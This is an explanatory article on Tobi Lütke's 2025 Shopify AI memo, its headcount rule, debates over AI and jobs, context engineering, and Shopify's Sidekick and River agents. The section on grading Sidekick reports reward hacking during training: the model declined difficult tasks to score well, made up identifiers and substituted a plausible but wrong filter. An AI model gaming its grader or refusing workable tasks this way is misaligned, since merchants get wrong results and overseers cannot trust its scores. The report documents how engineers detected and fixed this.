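# Tobi Lütke's AI memo and his opposition to AI regulation

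## Tobi Lütke and the April 2025 memo

Tobi Lütke is the co-founder and chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software lets businesses run online shops. He became a figure in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through a staff memo he made public on 7 April 2025. In it he told employees that "reflexive" use of AI was now a baseline expectation, and that teams wanting more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. He also opposes regulation aimed specifically at AI, and he has criticized effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk.

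Lütke grew up in Koblenz, Germany, where he was miserable at school and learned the programming language C from old mailing-list messages about the Linux operating system. He trained as a programmer through an apprenticeship, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in the 2024 Conversations with Tyler episode *Tobi Lütke on Creating Shopify for Americans as a German in Canada*. He moved to Canada after twenty years in Germany and started his company in Ottawa because his wife was studying there.

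In 2004 Lütke began writing software for Snowdevil, an online snowboard shop. The software soon looked more valuable than the snowboards, according to Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*. Lütke and his founding team launched it as Shopify in 2006. He had meant to handle only the technology but became chief executive in 2008. Shopify's programmers built it with Ruby on Rails, a free toolkit for web applications, and Lütke served on the toolkit's core team. The company went public in 2015 at a valuation of $1.27 billion. It now serves over 4 million merchants in more than 175 countries and has a market value above $100 billion, according to the biography accompanying Altman's interview *Tobi Lütke* (2026). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $3.17 billion, which the investment research firm Zacks put at 34 percent more than a year earlier.

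Most of the tools Lütke had in mind in the memo are built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. These models produce text or code in response to a prompt, which is the request or instruction a user writes. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. If a user asks about a fault in a program, a chatbot explains what might be wrong, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run it and try again if the fault remains.

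### How the memo came out

Lütke sent the memo to staff on 20 March 2025, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*. Eighteen days later he posted the whole text on X, saying he had heard that someone was leaking it "right now", as TechSpot reported. In a note above the text, he added that the leaker, whom he did not name, would "(presumably)" show it in bad faith.

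Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, called the memo a "leaked internal memo", while the programmer Willison (2025) described it on his blog as "self-leaked". The difference matters little for the content, since Lütke himself had released the text that circulated, and anyone can compare it with the headlines.

### The six expectations

Lütke required everyone at Shopify to learn to use AI in their own work, and mentioned roles for it such as critic, tutor and pair programmer. He wrote that staff were "welcome to try" opting out but that he did not think it was feasible, and he stated no penalty. He set no minimum amount of use and no test of what counts as using AI "effectively", and he did not define "reflexive". The word ordinarily means that an employee turns to AI as a matter of course, before weighing whether the task suits it. The advisory firm Forrester objected to that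 in *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* and advised "judicious" use instead. Nolan (2025), in *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*, listed chatbots' errors and data security among the known problems with AI at work. The memo contains no guidance on when to avoid AI, and no rule on checking a model's output or on which company data staff may give it.

The memo's next demand is that employees use AI in the prototype phase of GSD projects. GSD, short for "Get Shit Done", is the staff's name for Shopify's internal task-tracking system, according to BetaKit. Lütke's reason was that a prototype exists to teach the team something. Colleagues learn more from a rough version they can use than from a description, and AI lets one person make such a version in a fraction of the time it used to take. It is unclear how much AI is enough, because Lütke first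 wrote that AI must be "part of" the phase, and in the next sentence that AI exploration should dominate it. He gave no instructions for the later phases, when code has to be reliable and somebody has to maintain it.

Lütke also announced that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. He thought that many people give up after writing one prompt and getting a poor answer, and that feedback from peers would help them persist. He already spoke of learning to "load context", or give the model the background it needs, an idea he later developed under the name context engineering. He did not give the wording of the questions or explain how the answers would affect pay or promotion. Digital Commerce 360 reported that competence with AI would also become a formal factor in hiring decisions, but the memo contains nothing about how Shopify chooses among applicants.

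A year and a half later, Lütke partly answered the question of how much weight the review question carried. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reports him saying that the answers "didn't matter"; on this account, such a question is useful because it can give a company a reputation to live up to. *Tobi Lütke* (Dobler, 2026), a German report published the next day, also has him saying that the question never counted. If that is right, the question served as a signal and the scores did not matter. An employee who filled in the form in 2025 could not have known this from the memo, where Lütke presented the reviews as a source of useful feedback.

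Lütke said learning would be "self directed", but he required employees to share what they learned. He pointed them to an in-house chat tool, to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for developers, and to Slack channels where staff were already exchanging prompts. He wanted them to report failures as well as successes. He promised time to discuss AI in monthly business reviews and product development cycles, but he announced no course and set aside no working hours for practice, so employees with full schedules had to find the time themselves. It is also unclear how much sharing he expected.

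The headcount rule made the memo famous. Before a team asks for more staff or resources, it must "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI." Lütke suggested that teams imagine their area with autonomous AI agents already on the team, and thought the question could lead to "really fun discussions and projects". He did not specify whether a team would need to show a failed trial, a cost comparison or just a page of argument, or who would judge it. Nor did he define "resources", which could cover anything from a software license to a larger budget. He also did not say whether the rule applies to replacing someone who has resigned, which over a few years makes a large difference to the size of a company.

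The last expectation is that "everyone means everyone", including Lütke and the other executives. Lütke had already used agents himself the summer before to create his talk for Summit, a company event. But the memo includes no check on executives beyond the review questions that apply to all staff, and a chief executive's use of AI is hard for his subordinates to criticize.

### The argument for the rules

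Behind the six items lies a chain of reasoning, and its links differ a good deal in strength.

Lütke began by claiming that AI, unlike most tools, "acts as a multiplier". He wrote that some colleagues contribute ten times what anyone had thought possible, that the tools were now becoming "10X" too, and that he had seen many of these people use AI to get "100X the work done". Morales, in *Shopify CEO*, took the figure to mean tenfold people multiplied by tenfold tools, which fits the passage. Taken literally, it would mean that somebody finished a working year's tasks in two and a half days. Lütke gave no example, time period or unit of work. He also wrote that people were taking on tasks Shopify would not have chosen to tackle before, and those tasks have no earlier output to multiply. The "100X" is best read as his strong impression from watching his most enthusiastic staff.

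The productivity gains measured at the time were far smaller and went mainly to less skilled workers. In covering the memo, BetaKit cited a 2023 study of customer support agents from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, in which access to AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent on average. Novices and low-skilled workers gained 34 percent, while the most experienced saw no appreciable gain. A true multiplier would have raised everyone's output in the same proportion. The study shows that Lütke could not simply assume the best workers gain the most. It does not refute him, because he was talking mostly about gifted people doing other work with newer tools, and those tools have improved enormously since.

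He next claims that using AI well is a skill people learn by "using it a lot". He had some evidence from the summer of 2024, when he invited the whole company to tinker with AI. Many did, and he concluded that the invitation had been right but "too much of a suggestion". He gave no figures on how many staff took part or how much they improved, and he called his remark that people give up after a first prompt "my sense". Still, the claim that people learn AI by using it is the most believable part of his argument, since people learn most practical skills this way, and Forrester agreed that workers learn AI on the job from their successes and failures. It supports regular practice, but it is weaker support for using AI on every task, because part of the skill must be knowing where the tool fails.

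Lütke then compared Shopify to the Red Queen's race in the Alice stories, where one must keep running to stay in the same place. In a company that grows by 20 to 40 percent a year, he wrote, each person must improve by at least as much "just to re-qualify". Shopify's growth was within that range, as BetaKit reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was 31 percent higher than a year before. But the inference from company growth to personal improvement is much weaker, because a software company can add merchants with few extra hours of work, so its revenue may grow faster than the abilities of its staff, and it can also grow by hiring. Because the required improvement compounds, an employee who kept up for five years would have to become about two and a half times as good at the low end of Lütke's range and more than five times as good at the high end.

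The inference looks stronger if Shopify does not hire. If revenue rises by 30 percent and the number of employees stays the same, revenue per employee also rises by 30 percent, whatever the cause. Shopify had planned for something like this before the memo. In February 2025, its president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that headcount would stay "fairly flat" that year, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Lütke did not connect the growth argument to the headcount rule in the memo, but the rule limits hiring, which makes each employee's improvement more urgent.

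Lütke concluded that anyone who opts out of using AI will almost certainly stagnate, and that stagnation is "slow-motion failure". This follows if AI multiplies good work, if practice is the way to master it, and if the company needs its people to improve as fast as it grows. It also depends on an assumption he did not argue for, that nobody can improve fast enough without AI. That assumption was uncertain for a lawyer or a recruiter in March 2025. It is easy to grant for a programmer in late 2026, as Lütke has since told Farnam Street in an interview that the number of people at Shopify who really write code is "vanishingly small now".

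He had another reason that doesn't depend on any of these multiples. Shopify sells AI to its customers, and by then its products included Sidekick, an AI assistant for merchants. Lütke opened the memo by discussing merchants and how AI would increasingly do their work for them as well as advise them. People who design such products need to have used the models to know what they can and cannot do, though this argument applies more to product teams than to the accounts department.

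### A condition on asking, and the headlines about hiring

Many readers encountered a stricter version of the headcount rule than the one Lütke wrote. Nolan reported in Fortune that there would be no new hires unless staff could prove that AI could not do the job. The full headline of Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as “baseline expectation”* (2025) was closer to the memo, with no growth in headcount "until options explored".

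Lütke required a team to make its case before asking for more staff or resources. He wrote nothing about what happens afterwards, so a good case might still fail for lack of money. The team has to explain why it cannot reach its own goal with the AI it has. That is a much smaller claim than saying AI cannot do the job, which is close to impossible to prove because a better prompt or next month's model might manage it. Lütke applied the rule to additions and did not mention dismissing anyone.

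In the same earnings call in which he forecast a flat headcount, Finkelstein said that Shopify was still recruiting AI talent, according to The Logic. But Lütke left the standard of proof to the people who applied the memo's condition for hiring, so they could make it as strict as a ban.

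## The headcount rule, its imitators and the argument about jobs

The headcount rule puts the burden of proof on the team that wants more people, and Forrester doubted that any team could meet it. "You can't prove a negative," the firm objected. It added that the financial case for generative AI was hard to make, because most of the tools then on the market assisted workers and did not replace them. The first objection goes a little too far given Lütke's wording, since a team can show what it tried with AI and what was left undone. But when neither side has much evidence, the side that has to produce it usually loses, and under Lütke's rule that is the team asking for staff. He could instead have required managers to show that AI would do the work before they rejected a request.

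Forrester was more positive about how Lütke led the change. It approved of a chief executive repeatedly explaining in videos and town halls why AI matters. It also approved of employees sharing prompts in Slack, because it estimates that learning from colleagues counts for twice as much as formal teaching. But it thought he was wrong to leave learning up to each employee. It found that even sophisticated companies that do this get worse results than those that add courses and regular support.

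A later criticism is that Shopify pushed people to use AI without checking closely enough what they made with it. The Business Index's *Shopify's CEO Calls His Own Staff's AI Output "Slop Grenades"* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, blamed a "just use it" policy under which nobody checks the output. It appeared two days after *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported Lütke's own complaint about careless AI output.

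Lütke agrees with these critics on the principle. He told Farnam Street that a metric stops being a good one when it becomes the objective. Shopify learned this when it ran an internal leaderboard of AI use, which it removed after immediate bad effects, according to a summary of his interview with Altman. In the same interview, though, he described performance reviews that record whether an engineer worked with AI. Comparing AI to an exoskeleton, he said it would be "unkind" not to tell people that one of them was wearing one. Such a note can help a manager compare two people's results fairly. It also shows engineers who work without AI that someone has noticed, whatever Lütke now says about the review question.

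### Mandates at other companies

Duolingo, the language-learning company, came closest to Shopify's rule. On 28 April 2025, three weeks after Lütke published his memo, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would be "AI-first". It would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and a team would get more headcount only if it could not automate more of its work. Von Ahn said his model was Duolingo's decision in 2012 to build for mobile phones first. After a hostile public reaction, he reassured employees in May, writing that he did not see AI replacing what they do and that Duolingo was still hiring as fast as before, but this did little for the contractors.

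Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told his staff the same spring that AI threatened their jobs and his own. He saw little sense in hiring until existing staff had learned to do more. In September 2025, Fiverr cut about 250 jobs, roughly 30 percent of its workforce. Aaron Levie also declared his cloud storage company, Box, AI-first that spring, but he presented AI as a way to do more and spoke of reinvesting the savings.

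Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had told engineers to start using AI coding assistants within the week and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. His order gave engineers a deadline for setting up software, while Lütke's memo put a condition on hiring. That difference weakens the suspicion that Lütke, who has sat on Coinbase's board, influenced the order.

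The evidence that any of these orders imitated Lütke's memo is mainly their timing and their similarity to it. Von Ahn's headcount condition is so close to Lütke's that coincidence is hard to believe, but the other orders share little with the memo beyond urgency. All these executives were seeing the same new products in the spring of 2025, and some would probably have written something similar anyway.

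### Headcount at Shopify

The table shows Shopify's year-end headcount and revenue. The headcounts come from Forrester, except the 2025 figure, which comes from Sagan (2026), *Shopify makes cuts to its operations team in latest round of layoffs*. The 2025 revenue comes from YesPress' company profile, *Shopify*, and the earlier revenue comes from Shopify's annual results.

| Year | Employees at year-end | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
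|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11,600 | $5.6 billion | about $480,000 |
| 2023 | 8,300 | $7.1 billion | about $850,000 |
| 2024 | 8,100 | $8.9 billion | about $1.1 million |
| 2025 | about 7,600 | $11.6 billion | about $1.5 million |

Headcount fell by far the most in 2023, well before the memo, and revenue per employee also had its largest percentage rise that year. Shopify had grown during the pandemic on a bet that online shopping would jump ahead five or ten years. In July 2022 it cut 10 percent of its staff, nearly 1,000 people, and Lütke wrote to staff that the bet "was my call to make and I got this wrong" (Fortune, 2022). It cut another 20 percent in 2023 and gave up its logistics business.

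Smaller layoffs followed. *Shopify’s constant layoffs have left employees exhausted and afraid* (Sagan, 2025) drew on 13 people with knowledge of the cuts and found nearly monthly rounds through 2024 and several more in 2025. In March 2026 Finkelstein told a Morgan Stanley conference that headcount had fallen in each of the last eight to ten quarters. By his count, the decline began more than a year before employees learned of the headcount rule.

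The decline did speed up afterwards, from 200 employees in 2024 to about 500 in 2025, while Shopify's revenue grew faster. An effective headcount rule would produce this pattern, but three other factors could each account for part of the 500. Finkelstein had told investors before the memo that headcount would stay fairly flat, the AI tools improved a great deal during the year, and the layoffs drove people to look for jobs elsewhere. "Everyone is thinking about an exit plan," one source told Sagan.

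Measuring the rule's effect would require knowing how many requests for staff Shopify's teams made, how many they decided not to make, and how many vacancies they left open, before and after March 2025. Year-end totals don't show any of this. The layoffs Sagan could count in 2025 were small, including at least 13 people in January and at least 20 on one day in November. Unless many others went unnoticed, a good part of the fall must have come from people leaving and not being replaced. It therefore matters whether the rule covers replacements, which the memo doesn't specify.

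More recent figures are less precise. Lütke told Farnam Street in September 2026 that Shopify had 7,000 people in Slack, but a rounded count of Slack accounts is a poor measure of how many people the company employs.

Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, said in 2025 that the company planned to hire about 1,000 interns that year, which ran against the trend. The plan fitted Lütke's belief that young programmers would have an edge with AI because they had no old habits to unlearn. It doesn't show how many interns Shopify actually hired, and those who left within a few months may not have been counted in a December headcount.

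### Layoffs and hiring

In a May 2026 podcast interview, 20VC's *Shopify's Tobi Lütke on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* (2026), Lütke denied that AI is behind the recent layoffs in the technology industry. Podcast Digest's *Shopify CEO on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* and the interview archive page *Tobias Lütke on AI* both quote him as saying, "What you see right now is not AI layoffs." He said the companies had hired too many people, and that AI makes a perfect scapegoat because "it can't fight back". He borrowed the idea from René Girard, a French thinker who argued that communities settle their conflicts by uniting against a victim. Lütke does, however, expect AI to change people's roles, according to Video Highlight's *Shopify CEO on How AI is a Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs*.

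Shopify's history supports him for 2022 and 2023, when the company had overexpanded and AI could do little of its work. The explanation is weaker for the cuts in 2026. In January Shopify dismissed at least 53 people from its partnerships division, about a third of it, and in April at least 30 more, including people in operations and customer support. By then it had fewer employees than at any time since the cuts began. The company said it made the April cuts to "sharpen focus", while a former employee partly blamed "technological advancements". Sagan also reported that Shopify had reduced areas such as customer support as its AI improved, "though not always successfully".

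Customer support has been the longest test of the optimistic view of automation. Clara Shih, who built AI products at Salesforce and Meta, used to believe that automating routine questions would free support workers for better tasks. She has since told the technology newsletter Platformer that this has "primarily not been true".

Even if Lütke is right about every layoff, AI could still be costing people jobs, because a company can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 12 percent of the staff leave in a year and the company replaces half of them, it ends the year 6 percent smaller. Shopify shrank by about that much in 2025. The people who lose out are those who would have been hired, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs. According to Sagan's 2025 article, Shopify's executives told investors that AI was helping to keep headcount stable. Shopify's rule that teams must try AI before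 asking for more people is designed to have that effect.

The labor-market evidence fits a slowdown in hiring better than a wave of dismissals. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The lack of widespread displacement is consistent with Lütke's view, but he leaves out the loss of employment among young workers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

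In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for beginners would explain that pattern without AI. It explains the French and American gaps less well, because those are between more exposed and less exposed jobs. AI has probably reduced openings for young people in some occupations and some countries, but nobody has yet established by how much.

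### The same staff, a hundred times the output

Lütke hopes that in five years Shopify will still have 7,500 to 8,000 people, each a hundred times as productive. Productivity would have to multiply by about two and a half every year. Revenue per employee rose by roughly 40 percent in 2025, a strong result but far below that rate. If he meant revenue per employee, Shopify would take in more than a trillion dollars a year, more than any company does today. He presumably meant something like software output, which could rise a hundredfold and leave merchants only modestly better off.

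One might ask why a company with such employees would keep so many of them. Lütke's answer, in the Farnam Street interview, is that there are infinitely many things to do, that somebody has to choose among them, and that machines cannot take responsibility for the choice. The first point is sound to the extent that an economy has no fixed amount of work for machines to use up. But a company pays for a person only if the person adds more than they cost, and with capable agents that means comparing an agent working alone with an agent that has a human in charge. The need for someone to take responsibility is a reason for Shopify to keep some humans in charge, but it doesn't determine how many, and nothing else in the argument supports a figure of 7,500.

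### Smaller companies and more of them

Lütke's answer for people whom large companies no longer need is entrepreneurship. In *The Era of the Entrepreneur* (2026), a conversation at Toronto Tech Week with Shopify board member Lulu Cheng Meservey, he predicted that companies would become smaller and that there would be "vastly more of them". He argued that good engineers were scarce and only a few companies could afford them, so most people's ideas for products were never built. Now, he said, everyone has "a seven out of 10 engineer" on their phone for $200 a month, and the price will soon be $20 or $2. He told Farnam Street that about 1 percent of people have been able to build technology companies and products, and that the share could rise to 10 percent.

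Lütke called the one-person billion-dollar company "bullshit", though he granted that AI makes it possible. He asked why such a founder wouldn't spend some of the money to have somebody else around. Shopifreaks' *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke calls the one-person billion-dollar company "bullshit"* (2026) reports the exchange in cruder language. His answer is likable, but a founder's wish for company has little effect on the labor market.

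Whether the forecast is good for workers depends on how much companies shrink and how many more companies there are, and Lütke gives neither number. If the average company shrinks to a fifth of its present size, there must be five times as many companies to keep total employment the same. Amjad Masad, who runs the AI coding company Replit, makes a similar forecast but is franker about layoffs. He told Platformer that he expects more companies and more jobs overall, but that existing companies will get smaller and "will do layoffs — 100 percent sure". He also called it cruel to tell workers in their fifties to retrain.

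Figures on new businesses offer limited support for Lütke's forecast. The US Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The number was still about 5.2 million in 2024, two years after the release. Agents that can build a working product came later, so these figures cannot refute his forecast, but they show that business formation can surge for other reasons. Many applicants also never hire anyone.

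Another difficulty is that Shopify can wait for a founder to succeed, but the founder needs an income in the meantime. Lütke told Farnam Street that an entrepreneur who closes a shop after finding no market is no bad sign for Shopify, because the same person will probably try again. He cited the founder of the clothing brand Gymshark, who succeeded with his sixth store and delivered pizzas for income before that. Lütke's belief in entrepreneurship is evidently sincere, and he also runs a company that earns money when more people attempt it.

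### The end of the programmer's job

Lütke, who learned programming as an apprentice, said on David Senra's podcast on 22 November 2026 that the job of programmer, meaning someone who sits at an editor and writes code line by line, is over. *Shopify執行長稱「程式設計師」時代已結束* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), describes the role he thinks replaces it, in which people tell an AI in ordinary language what they need, design the system and verify the result. He advised engineers to become too good to ignore.

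This claim is about a task more than about employment. The newspaper noted that Shopify still has a human review every proposed change to its code. Specifying and checking software could in principle occupy as many people as writing it did, but it is different work, and Lütke has changed his mind about who does it well. He had expected beginners to gain most from AI, but by May 2026 he thought senior engineers did better because years of practice had taught them how to direct it. If other employers see the same thing, they have a reason to pass over beginners, who get that practice mostly by being employed.

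His view of the tools has changed just as much. At an event in the summer of 2025, he still saw AI coding as useful mainly for prototypes, according to BetaKit's *Shopify’s Tobi Lütke says his company is embracing AI to prevent stagnation*. He also called the idea that science and engineering degrees were losing their worth a "dangerous narrative", and said their value rises and falls with the demand for labor.

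## Context engineering and AI use at Shopify

On 18 June 2025, ten weeks after he published the memo, Lütke wrote on X that he preferred the term "context engineering" to "prompt engineering". He described the skill as "providing all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable" by a language model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, endorsed the term a week later. On 27 June Willison (2025) wrote that the term might have "sticking power".

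Lütke probably didn't coin the term "context engineering", but he gave it a short definition and brought it to a large audience. HackMD's *“Context Engineering” > “Prompt Engineering”* (2025), an unsigned note, credits him with having "coined (or at least popularized)" the phrase. But Lütke had written that he really liked the term, which would be odd if he had invented it, and Willison treated his post as one example of a usage that was already spreading.

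Prompt engineering usually means finding a better wording for a request. Context is everything the model receives. The diagram in Conffab's *The New Skill in AI is Not Prompting, It’s Context Engineering* (2025) includes the user's prompt alongside standing instructions, the conversation so far, long-term memory, the available tools and any information the software has looked up.

Suppose, for example, that a merchant asks a model why sales fell last week. Given only the question, the model can list common causes, such as a holiday, a price rise or an item out of stock, but it can't determine which one applies or even whether sales fell. Telling it to act as an expert retail analyst would improve little beyond the tone of the list.

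Suppose the software also supplies the order data, which show that orders dropped from 500 to 400 and that 90 of the 100 lost orders were from phone users. A change log shows that someone installed a discount banner on Tuesday, the day the drop began. The timing could be a coincidence, but the model can check if it has a tool for querying the store. If phone visitors fill their baskets as often as before but have stopped paying since Tuesday, while desktop visitors still pay, the banner may well be covering the payment button on small screens. The merchant can remove it and see whether the orders come back.

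The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering* quotes Karpathy's warning that too much context, or irrelevant context, can raise costs and lower performance. In the example, two years of change logs would contain dozens of other edits that happened to precede a dip in sales, and the model could mistake an old note about last year's slump for an explanation of this one. Lütke's "all the context" therefore has to mean all the context the task needs, and a large part of the work is deciding what to leave out.

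### Sidekick

Shopify ran into this problem when it built Sidekick, a chat assistant for merchants that can handle tasks across the whole store. The company also offers Shopify Magic, a set of AI features inside its existing tools for tasks such as drafting a product description or editing a photo.

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, an engineering post from August 2025, describes how Sidekick works. A merchant types a request, the model chooses an action, and Shopify's software carries it out and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the task is done. If a merchant asks which customers are from Toronto, Sidekick queries the customer data, applies the filter and shows the list. It can also write a product description for search engines and enter the text in the right form.

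The engineers kept adding tools to Sidekick. Each tool's purpose was clear when there were up to 20. Between 20 and 50, the boundaries between them blurred and combinations of tools had unexpected results. Beyond 50, there were several ways to do the same task. The system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, filled up with special cases and conflicting guidance, so the engineers moved much of the guidance out of it. Sidekick's software now returns the relevant instructions with a tool's data, when the model needs them. The aim was a context with "not a token less, not a token more", where a token is a word or part of a word. The engineers reported better performance on all metrics, but gave no numbers for this change. Sidekick also discards tool messages it has already processed and trims old parts of the conversation, according to ZenML's *Context Engineering for Production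 AI Assistants at Scale* (2025).

Barchart's *SHOP Q1 Deep Dive* reports management's statement that nearly four times as many shops used Sidekick each week in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Shopify did not say how many shops used it a year earlier. Merchants created over 12,000 custom applications with Sidekick that quarter, or about 3 for every 1,000 Shopify merchants, and AI generated nearly half of Shopify Flows, which are automated routines for running a shop. Lütke told Farnam Street in September that most people now use Shopify by talking to Sidekick, a much larger claim that these figures don't establish.

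### How Shopify graded Sidekick, and how the model cheated

People are too slow to grade every conversation, so Shopify uses language models as judges. To calibrate them, it had at least three product experts label real merchant conversations. The engineers then compared the judges' labels with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement two graders would reach by luck:

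κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80 percent of conversations and chance alone would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.6. Shopify's first judges scored 0.02, barely better than chance. After the engineers repeatedly rewrote the judges' prompts, the score reached 0.61, compared with a human baseline of 0.69.

The improvement is large, but the human baseline shows that experts often disagree about what a good answer is, and no automated judge can settle that disagreement. Shopify published no separate score for conversations its engineers had not used while rewriting the prompts, which would have been a harder test. Toloka, a contractor that worked with Shopify on the human labels, warns that an agent and its judge can both do well in evaluation and then become less accurate on real merchants' phrasing. Toloka has an interest in this warning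 because it sells a remedy, but Shopify's own experience in training supports it.

The engineers next used the judges to train a model with Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Shopify's score combined rule-based validity checks with a judge's assessment of whether the output did what the merchant wanted.

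The model found ways to score well without doing the work. Sometimes it explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task, and sometimes it made up identifiers. More subtly, it misused customer tags, the labels merchants attach to customers. When asked to find customers with the status "enabled", it learned to write `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'` instead of the correct filter, `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`. The tag filter looks plausible, but it finds only customers tagged with that word, quite possibly none.

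Shopify updated the rule-based checks and the judges to recognize these tricks. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93 to 99 percent, and the judges' average correlation from 0.66 to 0.75. After these changes, the more elaborate training produced whole conversations that were only as good as those from supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The engineers still presented this as the most important result.

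### River

Any Shopify employee can direct River, the company's internal agent, by mentioning it in a public Slack channel. River can read and write code, run tests, query company data and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. It does not work in direct messages, and an employee who tries one gets a polite suggestion to create a public channel.

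In *Learning on the Shop floor*, an internal post from May that Shopify later published, Lütke (2026) traced this rule to his apprenticeship at a Siemens subsidiary, where he learned to program by watching the best people and making them coffee. He wants Shopify to be a *Lehrwerkstatt*, or teaching workshop. Nobody else learns when an engineer works with an agent in a private window, but in a public channel a support engineer can watch how a backend engineer gets River to find the right log query and do the same the next day. Over 100 people follow Lütke's own channel. Willison compared the arrangement to the public channels of the image generator Midjourney.

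In the memo, Lütke asked employees to share what they learned, and with River they have to. He mentions the drawback only briefly, when he grants that asking for help feels different if the whole company can see the question. An employee with a basic question may prefer to ask a private chatbot, or not ask at all.

Lütke's best evidence for working in public is that the share of River's pull requests that employees merged rose from 36 to 77 percent in two months, without a new model or retraining. He credits colleagues who noticed where River got stuck and wrote down what it should have known, which is context engineering done across a company. River also reviews the day's conversations in off hours and writes instructions in text files, which the software loads into later sessions. However, the merge rate may also have risen because employees learned which requests River can handle or because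 reviewers became more trusting, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

According to Shopify's *Under the River*, the company decided in 2024, before the memo, to put all its code in one repository and make its programming environments reproducible, betting that AI would write more and more of the code. Some employees thought this was a waste of effort, but it also helped people, because missing documentation holds up a new employee as much as an agent. Lütke told Farnam Street about another change that helped both. River was spending 30 minutes at the end of each task working out which tests to run, so Shopify trained a separate model to choose them, which also helps programmers in a hurry.

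### How much of the code AI writes

In May 2026 Finkelstein told analysts that AI was behind well over half the coding at Shopify, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Shopify leaning deeper into AI, reports US$581M Q1 loss*. Lütke's estimate from September was for a different measure. He said that "up to about 50%" of pull requests now come out of conversations in the company chat.

Finkelstein's figure measures who writes the code and Lütke's measures where a change begins, so either could be right and the other wrong. A pull request can alter one line or ten thousand, so half the pull requests may not contain half the code. An engineer who directs 20 agents from a laptop raises Finkelstein's figure without affecting Lütke's.

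River's own share was much smaller in the spring. Lütke's May post put it at about one in eight of the pull requests merged in the previous week. If his September estimate measures the same thing, the share quadrupled in four months. River was spreading fast enough for that to be possible, but the May figure covers merged changes, while the September figure was an off-the-cuff estimate of how many changes employees create.

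Shopify's counts for River are also hard to reconcile. Lütke wrote that River opened 1,870 pull requests in one week, of which about 1,440 would be merged at a 77 percent merge rate. *Under the River*, written later, gives 3,536 merged pull requests in 30 days, or about 825 a week. Lütke may have picked an unusually busy week, or the two posts may use different counting methods. River ran 59,918 sessions in the same 30 days, or about 17 for every merged pull request. Many of the other sessions were presumably questions and searches, and some must have failed.

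### Lütke's own coding

Lütke programs with agents himself. In March 2026 he used one to speed up Liquid, the template engine he created in 2005, which turns a shop's data into web pages. He used a version of autoresearch, Karpathy's method of having an agent try a change, measure the result, keep the change if the result improves, and repeat. In about two days the agent ran around 120 experiments, which produced 93 commits, or saved changes. On the benchmark, Liquid became 53 percent faster at reading and rendering templates and created 61 percent fewer objects in memory.

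The gain came from many small savings. A new way of searching text cut reading time by about 12 percent, and another change stored the text form of the numbers 0 to 999 so that Liquid did not have to build it each time. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, called the total gain "truly impressive" for software that hundreds of contributors had been tweaking for 20 years. He also explained that the task suited an agent because Liquid had 974 unit tests to catch breaking changes, and the benchmark turned "make it faster" into a goal the agent could act on.

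Lütke was more reserved about the result, calling it "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the changes may suit the benchmark better than the templates merchants use. The tests show that Liquid still produces the right output, but they don't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code.

Lütke made the tool for this work with a colleague, David Cortés, who wanted to shorten a slow software build. Cortés writes on Shopify's engineering blog that an agent failed when he simply asked it for a faster build. He then had it test one idea at a time against a baseline of 19.1 seconds, and the build became 65 percent faster. Cortés threw out the agent's bad ideas, such as removing a lot of files. Lütke liked the tool and sent him 32 commits, which among other things let it track several metrics at once. When Cortés commented on the code, Lütke had a fix ready five minutes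 later.

### Slop grenades

Most work at Shopify has no benchmark, so somebody has to read it to judge whether it is good. In September 2026 Shane Parrish, who hosts Farnam Street's podcast, asked Lütke whether AI had made anything worse at the company. Lütke answered that lazy people now produce too much work, when they used to produce too little. Someone tells an agent to make a change, approves it without really reading it, and leaves colleagues to discover that it doesn't look right. Or someone sends an email that a model has made longer, and the recipient needs a model to shorten it. People at Shopify call these "slop grenades". Osmonbekov quotes Lütke as saying "You're just letting AI do the work for you", but Parrish said it and Lütke agreed.

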